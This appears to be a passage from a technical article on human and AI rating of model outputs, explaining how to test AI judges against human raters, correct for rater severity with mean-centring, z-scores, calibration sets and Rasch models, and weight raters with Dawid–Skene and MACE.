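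The test is also hard to use when each person rates only a few items, as crowdworkers often do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 raters judged ten pairs each. Ten pairs were too few to show whether the judge had really beaten a given person, so the study reported only how often the judge did at least as well as the human it replaced. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, suited the method better. It used the test, with the margin set to zero, to find a cheap group of three models that beat every human rater.

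Calderon, Reichart and Dror later helped write a replacement, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). Eleven of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet the original test's requirement that the same people rate every item. The new test doesn't use the raters' identities. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha before and after replacing one of the three with the AI's rating. The AI passes if the drop in alpha is reliably smaller than 10% of the human disagreement. If the humans' alpha is 0.6, for example, the mixed group's alpha has to stay above about 0.56.

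In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, the new test accepted 98% of the AI raters that were more accurate than the humans and under 5% of those that were less accurate. It did better than the original alt-test at the same error rate. Omar and colleagues could check this on only one real dataset, a set of labelled photographs, and the results were similar. Eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

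Current models still fail often. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 95 of 201 combinations, even when each model used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. The task mattered more than the model. With the standard prompt, every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a stricter comparison. They replaced each human in turn with an AI model and tested whether the group's alpha stayed about the same. The model passed for film ratings but not for judging the truth of political claims. Omar and colleagues object that this method rejects an AI that makes the group more consistent, which is often an improvement. On questions of opinion, though, higher agreement may just mean that the AI has hidden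 real differences between people, so Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of their own method for those cases.

A model can pass the test on the whole pool of raters but fail it within some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues drew raters from the whole pool. When they repeated the test separately within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

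## How can harsh and lenient raters be put on one scale?

Harsh but consistent raters such as C, who scores every answer 20 points below A, are worth keeping. Calibration corrections are meant to remove their severity after the ratings are collected. Each method needs an estimate of that severity, and a poor comparison makes the estimate unreliable.

### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction, mean-centring, measures every score from the rater's own average:

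adjusted score = score − rater's average score

On the full table, subtracting each rater's average completely removes the difference in harshness. A averages 55 and C averages 35, so A's 90 and C's 70 for answer 1 both become +35.

The method treats any difference between two raters' averages as a difference in severity. That is right only if the raters scored equally good answers. Suppose A scores only answers 1 to 3 and C scores only answers 4 to 6:

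| Method | Average for answers 1–3 | Average for answers 4–6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 76.7 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| Mean-centring | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding 20 points to C's scores | 76.7 | 33.3 | 43.3 |
| A's own scores for all six answers | 76.7 | 33.3 | 43.3 |

The raw gap is 20 points too big because it includes C's harshness. Mean-centring removes that harshness but also removes the real difference in quality. It also misorders individual answers. C's 30 for answer 4 becomes +16.7, while A's 90 for answer 1 becomes +13.3, so an answer that A would rank fourth now ranks first.

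These six scores can't reveal the mistake, because a lenient rater scoring average answers and an average rater scoring good answers produce the same numbers. If both raters also score answers 3 and 4, and A gives them 60 and 50 while C gives them 40 and 30, the 20-point offset becomes visible. Adding it to C's scores recovers the gap of 43.3.

Randomly assigning answers to raters makes mean-centring safer, though not exact. Suppose the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 25 points. If a rater gets 30 answers at random, their average quality will typically differ from the overall average by 25 / √30 = 4.6 points, and mean-centring wrongly treats that difference as the rater's severity or leniency. If raters typically differ in severity by 10 points, mean-centring helps because it replaces an error of 10 points with one of 4.6. If they differ by only 3, it adds more error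 than it removes.

### Z-scores

A z-score, the standardised score used in Direct Assessment, also allows for differences in spread:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Standardising also assumes that the answers each rater saw were equally varied in quality, and it gives careless raters the same influence as careful ones. Careless rater D's scores have a standard deviation of 8.9, against 27.4 for A's, so standardising makes D's differences about three times as large relative to A's. In the raw four-rater average, D's scores put answer 2 ahead of answer 1 by 2.5 points. After standardising, the lead grows to almost 13 points on A's scale, and answer 5 falls just below answer 6, although A, B and C all put it 10 points ahead. It makes sense to deal with careless raters before standardising, as Direct Assessment did by screening its workers.

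WMT, the machine translation conference, has long ranked systems by their average z-scores. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) examines how this affected the rankings from 2018 to 2020. The concern is that a z-score depends on the other scores in the batch, so a system can gain from appearing beside a terrible competitor and lose from appearing beside a human translation. For example, a score of 50 becomes a z-score of 0 in a batch scored 25, 50, 50 and 75, but +0.39 in a batch scored 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch scored 25, 50, 75 and 100.

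In 2018 this mattered little, because nearly every batch contained sentences from every system, so the systems all gained or lost together. From 2019, WMT also had raters score sentences in the context of their documents. A batch then held a few longer passages and often couldn't cover all the systems.

If z-scores removed only differences between raters, deleting one system should not reorder the others. Knowles deleted systems, recomputed everything and counted the language pairs in which the order of the remaining systems changed:

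| What Knowles removed | Sentences rated in isolation | Sentences rated in document context |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Many of these changes were swaps between systems of nearly equal quality, which are a minor concern. But removing the human translations also changed which systems differed significantly in 12 of the 25 rankings with context, compared with 1 of the 21 without context.

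Deleting data could itself cause some instability, so Knowles also kept every rating and lowered the scores of the human translations by dividing them by 1.25 to 10. In the 2020 English-to-German results, a system from AFRL began slightly ahead of PROMT_NMT, with no significant difference. Dividing by 1.25 or 1.5 made AFRL significantly better, and dividing by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better, although the raw scores of both systems were unchanged. Knowles chose this case because it was dramatic, but it shows that a standardised ranking can depend on what else is being evaluated.

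### Calibration sets

Knowles suggested calibration sets as a fair basis for estimating the average and spread of each rater's scores. WMT collected them in 2022 for six language pairs, with up to 100 sentences each. Knowles and Lo used them to study how 8 to 17 raters per language pair scored the same material.

The raters used the 0–100 slider in different ways. For English to Japanese, one rater never went below 52, while most gave at least some scores under 25. Another used only 13 different values, nearly all close to the labelled marks on the slider. In earlier years, when the marks were at other points, the raters who clustered their scores did so around those points. Knowles and Lo considered both habits reasonable, since the instructions didn't say whether to use the whole scale or stay near the marks.

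Z-scores can give harsh and lenient raters the same average and spread, but they don't change the shape of each person's scores. Someone who sorts translations into four groups still has four groups afterwards. In the most extreme case, a rater scored all 100 sentences between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. One point was about six pixels wide on one version of the slider, yet after standardizing, one point from this rater counts as much as 26 points from someone with a standard deviation of 20.

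Rescaling cannot fix low agreement between raters. The median rank correlation between two raters was 0.25 for English to Japanese and ranged from 0.14 to 0.48 across the six language pairs. Rank correlation ignores severity and spread, so correcting both perfectly would not change these figures.

The calibration set does help with another weakness in WMT's procedure. For some language pairs, the organisers computed z-scores by batch instead of by rater, so two translations given the same score by one rater could get different z-scores. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between a rater's raw scores and z-scores fell to 0.76. Computing z-scores from each rater's average and spread on the calibration set preserves the order of that rater's scores. Any difference between raters' averages on the set also comes from the raters, not the translations.

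Calibration takes up a smaller share of a rater's work when that person rates more items. The median English-to-Chinese rater scored 3,600 sentences after the 100-sentence calibration set, so calibration was under 3% of the total. For English to Japanese, the median was 800 sentences and calibration was 11% of the total. A crowdworker who rates 30 videos and leaves would spend most of the session on calibration.

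The calibration set must also resemble the real task. Knowles and Lo found that raters mostly kept their habits from the calibration set in later batches, which supports using the set to predict their scores. But a set of only excellent and terrible translations would be a poor guide to how raters score the ones in between.

### Comparing scores across languages

Raters who speak different languages can't score the same translations, yet a company may need to know whether its Hindi system is as good as its Portuguese one. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem at Meta in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*. Their raters were professional translators with at least three years' experience who had completed training for the task. Because they all knew English, they could all score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each with a machine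 translation and a human one, from 1 to 5 for how closely the meanings matched. The team picked pairs on which earlier raters had agreed and used those raters' scores as the consensus.

adjusted score = score + (consensus average − rater's average on the calibration set)

If the consensus average is 3.0 and a rater averages 3.2, the team subtracts 0.2 from all of that rater's scores. In practice, it took the median of the raters' scores for each sentence, then applied the shift to each language pair.

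The shifts changed the ranking of the languages. For translation into English, the Hindi score fell from 4.94 to 4.64 and the Slovenian score from 4.88 to 4.47, while the Bulgarian score rose from 3.70 to 4.19. Portuguese, which had ranked below Hindi and Arabic, moved above both.

There was no true score to check these results against. Licht and colleagues pointed out that Portuguese is close to English and that the system had plenty of Portuguese training data, so the new order was more plausible. The correlation with an automatic measure of translation quality also rose, from 0.80 to 0.85 across both directions. Assuming instead that human translations are equally good in every language gave 0.83, and using both anchors, which let the correction stretch the scores as well as shift them, gave 0.84. The simple shift did best, but the differences are small and automatic measures are imperfect.

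Licht and colleagues also acknowledge a fair objection to their design. Comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing a Hindi sentence with an English one, and a rater could be strict on one and lenient on the other.

### Estimating severity without a common set

A project can estimate severity from ordinary overlaps, where raters happen to score some of the same items. Video-quality testing that follows ITU practice does this with the additive model of quality, severity and error introduced earlier. The analyst takes three steps:

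1. Average all the scores for each video.
2. For each viewer, average the differences between that viewer's scores and the video averages. This is the viewer's estimated severity.
3. Subtract it from all the viewer's scores.

This gives the same result as mean-centring when every viewer scores every video. Otherwise, it compares viewers only through the videos they have in common, so getting good videos no longer makes a viewer look lenient.

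When raters overlap only partially, however, a single pass removes too little of the difference in severity. Suppose A scores answers 1 to 4 and C scores answers 3 to 6. On the two answers they share, A is 10 points above their average and C is 10 below. On the others, each is the only rater and so matches the average exactly. Step 2 therefore puts A's severity at +5 and C's at −5, which accounts for only 10 of the 20 points between them. Each repeat of the steps on the corrected scores removes half of the remaining difference. The total corrections approach −10 for A and +10 for C, and the gap between answers 1–3 and answers 4–6 comes out at 43.3, the correct value.

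Two shared answers were enough here only because C's scores follow A's without error. If each rater's error is typically 10 points, an offset estimated from two shared answers will typically be wrong by 10 points, and one estimated from 50 will be wrong by about 2. For example, the careful raters A and B have the same average over all six answers, but if they shared only answers 2 and 3, B would look 10 points more lenient.

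The overlap can be indirect. Raters A and C can be compared through rater B if B shares items with both. Errors add up along such a chain, so long chains give unreliable estimates. A group of raters that shares no items with the others can't be compared with them this way.

### The many-facet Rasch model

A fixed offset can't be right everywhere on a scale with a minimum and maximum. C gave answer 6 a 0, and a rater 20 points harsher than C would also have had to give it a 0. Raters who pick whole numbers from 1 to 5 give the minimum or maximum score even more often.

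The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, puts severity into the odds of each score instead of the score itself. For neighbouring scores k − 1 and k,

log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

Difficulty belongs to the criterion, since it may be harder to earn a high mark for coherence than for accuracy. The threshold describes how hard it is to move from one score to the next. If an output has quality 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0, a rater with severity 0 prefers the higher of two adjacent scores with odds of e¹ to 1, or 73% of the time. A rater with severity 1 does so 50% of the time. If the output's quality is 5, the figures are 99.3% and 98.2%. Severity therefore has a large effect on the rating of a middling output and almost none on that of an excellent one, as happens near the top of a real scale.

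Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish gave each rater separate thresholds in their analysis of the OpenAI summaries. A rater who avoids extreme scores has thresholds that are far apart, because only a very good or very bad summary moves that person off the middle scores. Separate thresholds let the model correct for how each rater uses the scale as well as how severe the rater is.

They also fitted a model with no rater terms. In its ranking, one of the models trained on human feedback rose from third to second among the language models, but T5 stayed first. This suggests that the rater terms are the main reason the ranking changed. Because they fitted each source of summaries separately, the results have no common zero point, so a quality of 1 for one source may not mean the same as a quality of 1 for another.

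The model depends on overlap as much as simpler methods do. The hate speech scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used relies on 70 reference comments, each rated by more than 200 people, as a calibration set.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to SummEval, another collection of summary ratings. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored 1,600 summaries on four qualities from 1 to 5. After accounting for each rater's severity, the difficulty of each quality and the thresholds, the model's predictions still typically differed from the actual scores by 0.9 points, so much of the disagreement was not due to severity.

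Their quality scores also depended on whose ratings were included, even after the adjustment for severity. The rank correlation between the adjusted scores and those from seven of the larger AI judges in the study was 0.41 when the human scores came from all eight people and 0.69 when they came from the three experts. Agreement with AI judges doesn't prove that the experts were right.

The model normally treats a rater's severity as constant, but it may change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that the same rater's estimated severity varied from one source of summaries to another, though some of the estimates came from small samples. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes how raters may also become harsher or more lenient as they work, or let one item influence their judgment of the next. If a rater's severity drifts, a single offset corrects the early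 ratings too much and the late ones too little, or the reverse.

Severity may also be an opinion worth keeping, as with the hate speech ratings. In *VetScore* (2026), people scored how much harm claims in answers to veterinary questions could cause, and the researchers interpreted a rater's severity as sensitivity to potential harm.

### How much does correction help?

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested corrections by asking whether a repeated study would rank the systems the same way. They had nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, mostly single sentences, translated from English into German and Chinese. Thirteen professional translators marked each error as major or minor. A formula turned the errors into a penalty, so a perfect translation scored 0.

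For each document, the same three people had rated the output of every system, so the team could simulate many smaller studies with different rater assignments by drawing subsets of these ratings. It then compared the simulated studies in pairs. A pair is stable if every significant difference in the first study points the same way in the second, even if it is not significant there. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that are stable.

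This test is strict because a single reversal makes a pair fail, even if its many other findings are correct. A study that found no significant differences would pass automatically, which could reward weak studies. This probably mattered little here, because many of the systems differed so much that almost every simulated study found significant differences between them.

Riley and colleagues compared four ways of treating the scores:

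- **No correction.**
- **Mean normalisation**, which multiplies each rater's penalties by a constant so that all raters have the same average. Multiplying keeps a perfect translation at 0, whereas subtracting an average would not.
- **Error normalisation**, which then gives raters who marked more errors a larger scale, on the theory that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones.
- **Z-scores.**

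Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was not always large when the work was well organised. For English to German, it was quite small in studies with many documents. The gain was greater when a few people did most of the rating, and when outputs went to raters without regard to which system they came from. Mean normalisation helped slightly less than z-scores in that last case, and error normalisation helped little. The team therefore recommended z-scores only weakly.

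It strongly recommended having one rater judge all the systems' translations of the same document. This about doubled stability for English to German compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater an equal share of every system's output, but from different documents, also helped a good deal, though usually less. When one rater judges both systems on the same document, the rater's severity affects both equally, as with C in the full table. So does any strong opinion about how a legal text or a news story should sound, so neither has to be estimated and corrected for.

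Studies that split the work equally among raters were more stable for German, while studies in which a few people did most of the work were more stable for Chinese. Riley and colleagues thought excessive noise in the Chinese ratings explained the exception, so they still recommended equal shares, together with clear guidelines and training.

Riley and colleagues found that, with a fixed budget, it is better to have one person rate each translation than to have two people rate half as many. That advice suits professionals who already know the task, but using it with crowdworkers would remove the overlap needed to estimate severity and leave-one-out agreement. It also applies to rankings of systems, not to scores of individual answers, for which a single rating is often too noisy. Riley and colleagues also note that a stable ranking may not be accurate, since a method could produce the same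 wrong ranking every time.

### When every rater leans the same way

Some biases affect the whole pool, so comparing raters can't correct them. For example, people who look for something rare in luggage or medical images get used to saying no and miss more of the real cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this bias in people who sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous blast cells and normal ones.

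In the first set of experiments, individual students missed 51% of the blast cells when these made up a tenth of the images. Taking the majority vote of seven people increased the share missed. If each person has a 40% chance of spotting a blast cell, the chance that at least two out of three spot it is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.35, and it keeps falling as the group grows.

The team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where participants label medical images in contests for small prizes. Blast cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition. Mixed in were images with known answers, after which participants saw whether they had been right. Some participants gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities. The team corrected the probabilities with this formula:

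ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes them away from 50%. For instance, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, the odds triple, so a probability of 0.30 becomes 0.56 and the label changes from normal to blast. The team chose α and β to fit the images with known answers.

When 20% of the images with feedback were also blast cells, the average of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blast cells. Correcting each person's probabilities before averaging them raised the miss rate to about 55%. Also correcting the averages lowered it to about 9%, with only about 3% of normal cells wrongly called blasts.

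The reason is probably that a person who is unsure about a rare event is right to give a probability below one half. When nine such people all lean slightly towards yes, their combined evidence is strong, but the average of their numbers is still below one half. The data fit this explanation, since about three quarters of the images with an average of roughly 30% to 40% were blast cells. Correcting individuals made each person better calibrated but left the group too cautious, and the second correction fixed that. The experiment did not try correcting the averages alone, so it can't show whether correcting individuals first was worth doing.

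This correction needs images with known answers, which a project about taste or helpfulness doesn't have. The improvement did carry over to AI systems, though, as image classifiers trained on the corrected labels missed fewer blast cells than those trained on any of the other labels from the same condition.

### Training before rating or correction afterwards?

Epping and colleagues also tried to prevent the bias by showing other participants feedback images of which half were blast cells, while keeping blast cells at 20% of the unlabelled images. These participants missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so their errors were more balanced. The change cost nothing, and it also worked for yes-or-no answers, which the formula can't correct.

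Training and discussion usually mean having raters score a few examples, compare their answers and agree on what the scores mean. They work better than rescaling when raters understand the task differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean "polite" and another takes it to mean "informative", they will rank the same responses differently, and shifting or rescaling their scores can't reconcile them. The same is true of the raters who treated WMT's slider as a handful of categories. Knowles and Lo suggest telling raters how to use the slider and showing them example translations with the expected range of scores.

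Correcting scores cannot restore errors that nobody marked, but a second review can catch some of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed error markings that they or a colleague had made. Translators reviewing their own work added 30% as many errors as they had first marked for Chinese to English, and 41% as many for English to German. For the German translations, two separate sets of raters agreed on 57% of comparisons between systems' translations after one pass and 66% after both sets had done a second.

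Reviewers may defer to existing markings even when they are wrong. When the team planted false errors among the markings, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged. Agreement that comes from deferring to a colleague is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged independently. This is also a reason to hold discussions on practice items and have people rate the real ones alone.

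Correction is a better remedy than training when raters order the items similarly but use different parts of the scale. Licht and colleagues' professional raters still differed in strictness after instruction and training, and shifting their scores by a few tenths of a point corrected this. Correction is also the only option once the ratings have been collected, and often the only affordable one for crowdworkers who do ten minutes' work each. Training is more likely to be worthwhile for long-serving raters, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research that found few large rater effects in the pools of educational testing companies.

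A longer project can combine the two by estimating severity early and using it to decide whom to retrain, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend. It then has to estimate severity again after the retraining. If C, the harshest rater in the pool, becomes 15 points more lenient after feedback, adding the old 20-point offset would make C's adjusted scores too high.

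## Can raters be weighted instead of excluded?

Calibration can put A and C on one scale, but it can't make careless rater D's scores informative. Excluding D requires a cut-off and discards any good ratings D gave. Weighting keeps every rating and gives more accurate raters more influence. A severity model that also estimates each rater's typical error can do this for numerical scores. Statisticians use a different family of models for labels.

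Suppose three raters judge whether an answer is acceptable. Two of them are right 60% of the time, and both say yes. The other is right 90% of the time and says no. A majority vote gives yes. If acceptable and unacceptable answers are equally common and the raters make their mistakes independently, the chance of getting these three votes is:

- 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if the right label is yes
- 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if the right label is no

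The probability that no is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.80.

Each vote multiplies the odds that its label is right by the rater's chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. That factor is 1.5 for a rater who is right 60% of the time and 9 for one who is right 90% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters (1.5⁵ = 7.6) but not six (11.4). Someone who guesses between two labels has a factor of 1, so their vote has no effect and no exclusion rule is necessary. The result also depends on the mix of items. If two 60% raters call an answer acceptable and a 90% rater disagrees, the 90% rater has an 80% chance of being right when half of all answers are acceptable, but only a 31% chance when nine in ten are.

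### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

This calculation needs each rater's accuracy, which seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this while studying errors in patients' records. Their model gives each rater a table of error rates, which lists how often that person uses each label for items of each true kind. The error rates and the true labels are then estimated in turn:

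1. Take the majority label of each item as its provisional true label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that rater's error rates. Also estimate how common each true label is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for every item, as in the vote above.
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, so that an item with an 80% chance of being acceptable counts as 0.8 of an acceptable item. Then repeat step 3, and continue until the numbers settle.

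Statisticians call this the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

The invented ratings show what the error rates add. Suppose each of the four raters accepts any answer that they scored 60 or higher:

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, careful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
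| C, careful but harsh | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| D, careless | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Compared with the majority, A and B make no mistakes, but six answers are too few to conclude that anyone is perfect. A common precaution is to add one to every count, which turns three out of three into four out of five. The first round then gives these error rates:

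| Rater | Accepts acceptable answers | Accepts unacceptable answers | Effect of a yes on the odds | Effect of a no on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80% | 20% | Multiplies by 4 | Divides by 4 |
| C | 60% | 20% | Multiplies by 3 | Divides by 2 |
| D | 60% | 60% | None | None |

C's yes counts for more than C's no, because a harsh rater rejects some good answers but rarely accepts a bad one. D accepts good and bad answers equally often, so D's votes have no effect. The odds that answer 3 is acceptable are 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. After several more rounds the probability settles at about 0.82, and none of the majority labels change.

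In an example from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), two of three raters choose category 1, but the model gives category 2 a probability of 0.89. This is because category 2 is four times as common and the two raters who chose category 1 often do so when it is wrong. If the categories were equally common, the probability of category 2 would be about 0.66.

### Raters who know and raters who guess

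*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed a simpler model called Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE). In this model, a rater either knows an item's true label and gives it, or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always picking the first option. The model estimates how often each rater knows the answer, which serves as a trust score, and how they guess when they don't.

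Suppose a rater knows the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guesses "safe" nine times in ten. The rater will label an unsafe answer "unsafe" 64% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) and a safe one "unsafe" 4% of the time. A vote of "unsafe" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by 16, and a vote of "safe" multiplies the odds that it is safe by 2.7.

MACE needs far fewer estimates than Dawid–Skene when there are many labels. With ten labels, Dawid–Skene estimates 90 error rates per rater, while MACE estimates ten numbers. But MACE assumes that people who try are always right, which Hovy and colleagues admit is unrealistic, so it counts honest mistakes as guesses.

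MACE was at least as accurate as majority voting on three sets of crowdsourced language judgments that also had expert labels. Its accuracy was 0.93 against 0.90 for majority voting on whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.94 against 0.93 on the order of events. Both methods reached 0.99 on word meanings, where nearly everyone was right.

MACE was better at identifying good raters than at improving the labels. With the better of two ways of fitting the model, its trust scores correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91 on all three datasets, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a rater's average percentage agreement with the others. Average kappa did worst on word meanings, at 0.13, because one label dominated there. Hovy and colleagues kept every rater and only changed how much each vote counted, though some projects use the trust scores to exclude raters.

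The model's output also identifies doubtful labels. When Hovy and colleagues left out the 10% of items with the least certain labels, accuracy rose to at least 0.95 on the sentence task and 0.97 on the event-ordering task. Dropping these items would make a benchmark easier, so its builder could send them to more raters instead.

Checkpoint questions can also help set the weights. Hovy and colleagues let the user fix the labels of items with known answers, so those items serve only to estimate how far to trust each rater. This used the known answers more effectively than majority voting did, especially when there were few of them. A rater who fails a check loses some influence, and the project doesn't have to decide how many failures justify removal.

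### Adding the difficulty of items

Dawid–Skene treats every item with the same true label as equally hard. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on easy items and 65% on hard ones, for an average of 80%. When three raters agree, a model that uses only the average gives their label a 98% chance of being right, but the actual chance on a hard item is 86%.

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, therefore extend the model with ideas from educational testing, where the raters correspond to students and the items to test questions:

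chance of a correct label = g + (1 − g) × logistic(d × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. Each item has a difficulty, a discrimination d, which is how sharply it separates able raters from weak ones, and a chance g that a rater gets it right by guessing. Each rater has one ability for positive items and another for negative items, so the model can still describe harsh and lenient raters. If g is 0, d is 1 and every item is equally difficult, the formula reduces to Dawid–Skene.

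Han and colleagues fitted several models to five dentists' judgments of tooth decay in X-rays and to crowdworkers' judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid–Skene predicted more split votes than the raters produced. The model with difficulty and discrimination parameters but no guessing parameter predicted held-out ratings best on both datasets, but none of the models closely matched the overall pattern of the crowdworkers' ratings.

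These tests measured how well the models describe ratings, not whether they recover the right labels. Hovy and colleagues' model does not include difficulty, yet on the sentence task it matched the accuracy of an earlier model that does.

### How much better than majority voting?

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six datasets that have both crowdsourced labels and independent correct answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which balance missed labels against false ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The method in the last column adds item difficulty to Dawid–Skene-style error rates. The spread is the standard deviation of raters' accuracy in percentage points.

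| Dataset | Labels per item | Average labels per rater | Spread of raters' accuracy | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | With item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4 | 67 | 24 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 137 | 17 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Lookalike animals | 5 | 2,603 | 15 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
| Sentence pairs | 10 | 34 | 12 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
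| Photographs (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 201 | 6 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 200 | 6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Weighting helped most where raters differed most in accuracy. The music genre dataset had the largest spread in accuracy and by far the largest gain, while the two photograph datasets had the smallest spread and almost no gain. Majority voting already weights raters equally, which is appropriate when they are equally accurate. The photographs also had 51 labels each, so majority voting left almost no errors to correct.

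No weighting method performed best on every dataset. Dawid–Skene beat MACE on the animals, probably because people confuse particular lookalike species and its error rates can capture those confusions. MACE did better on music, where each rater had labelled fewer items. On the sentence pairs, the gains over majority voting were small enough to be due to chance.

Wullschleger and colleagues also took up to half the raters who labeled the animal pictures and replaced their labels with random ones. The advantage over majority voting grew with the number of random raters. The models that include item difficulty did worse than Dawid–Skene when few raters were random and better when many were.

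### How many labels does each rater need?

These results don't establish a fixed minimum number of labels per rater. Music raters averaged only 67 labels each, but a few people did much of the labeling, and the method can estimate their reliability best. The number needed also depends on how many categories raters choose from and how rare some of those categories are.

Even when the right answers are known, a rater who gets 80 out of 100 right has a true accuracy between about 71% and 87% (a 95% interval). Across that range, the rater's vote could multiply the odds that a label is correct by anything from 2.4 to 6.7. With 20 items and the same 80% success rate, the interval is 58% to 92%. The uncertainty is greater when the right answers are themselves estimates. If only 5% of the answers are unsafe, about five of a rater's 100 labels can be used to measure how well they spot unsafe answers.

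In Thomas and colleagues' video benchmark, a full Dawid–Skene table would require estimating 90 error rates for each rater from 30 ratings. Merging the ten-point scale into two or three categories would help, but it would discard much of the detail in the ratings.

Another option is to pull the estimates for raters who have given few ratings towards more typical values. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) found that plain Dawid–Skene quickly became less accurate when data were scarce, while a version with this adjustment stayed accurate. The data were simulated from the Dawid–Skene model itself, so the poor results were due to the shortage of data, not a wrong model.

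### When raters share an error

The calculations multiply the raters' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent once the true label is known. Suppose six raters who are each right 60% of the time say "yes", and one who is right 90% of the time says "no". If their mistakes are independent, "yes" has a 56% chance of being right. But if the six always make the same mistakes, their votes should count as one, and "no" has an 86% chance of being right.

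*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes Dawid–Skene as a kind of popularity contest for labels, because it estimates raters' accuracy from their agreement with one another. A careless habit shared by most of the pool therefore distorts its results, including the estimated accuracies, just as it distorts leave-one-out agreement. Majority voting gets the same items wrong, but Dawid–Skene also assigns unwarranted confidence to the wrong labels.

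Passonneau and Carpenter's study of word meanings shows why a model's high confidence in its labels needs an outside check. They collected up to 25 crowdworker labels per sentence for 45 words. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of their model's labels had an estimated probability above 0.99. Yet trained annotators agreed with the model's labels less often than with the crowd's most popular label. Passonneau and Carpenter argue that the model was more trustworthy than a single trained annotator. That may be true, but the study had no independent correct answers to test it against.

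The starting point also matters. In a yes-or-no task, a model in which most raters are reliable can fit the votes just as well as one in which every label is reversed and most raters are usually wrong. Starting from the majority label steers the estimates towards the first model, as long as most majority labels are right. Han and colleagues instead assume that no rater does worse than guessing.

Raters can also be expert in different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) simulated a task with two types of item and raters who were each good at only one of them. Dawid–Skene gave most of the weight to experts in one type and mislabelled the other, so majority voting did better. A benchmark that mixes programming questions with poetry could have this problem, and fitting a separate model to each type of item would reduce it.

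### When there is no single right answer

These models assume that each item has one true label, so they treat every disagreement as a rater's error. For example, six of ten raters might prefer detailed answers and four prefer brief ones, with the two preferences conflicting on 40% of the items. The model will then estimate that the six are almost always right and the four are right about 60% of the time. Even if it puts the six at only 95%, it will give odds of millions to one that the detailed answer is better on an item where they conflict, although only 60% of the raters preferred it.

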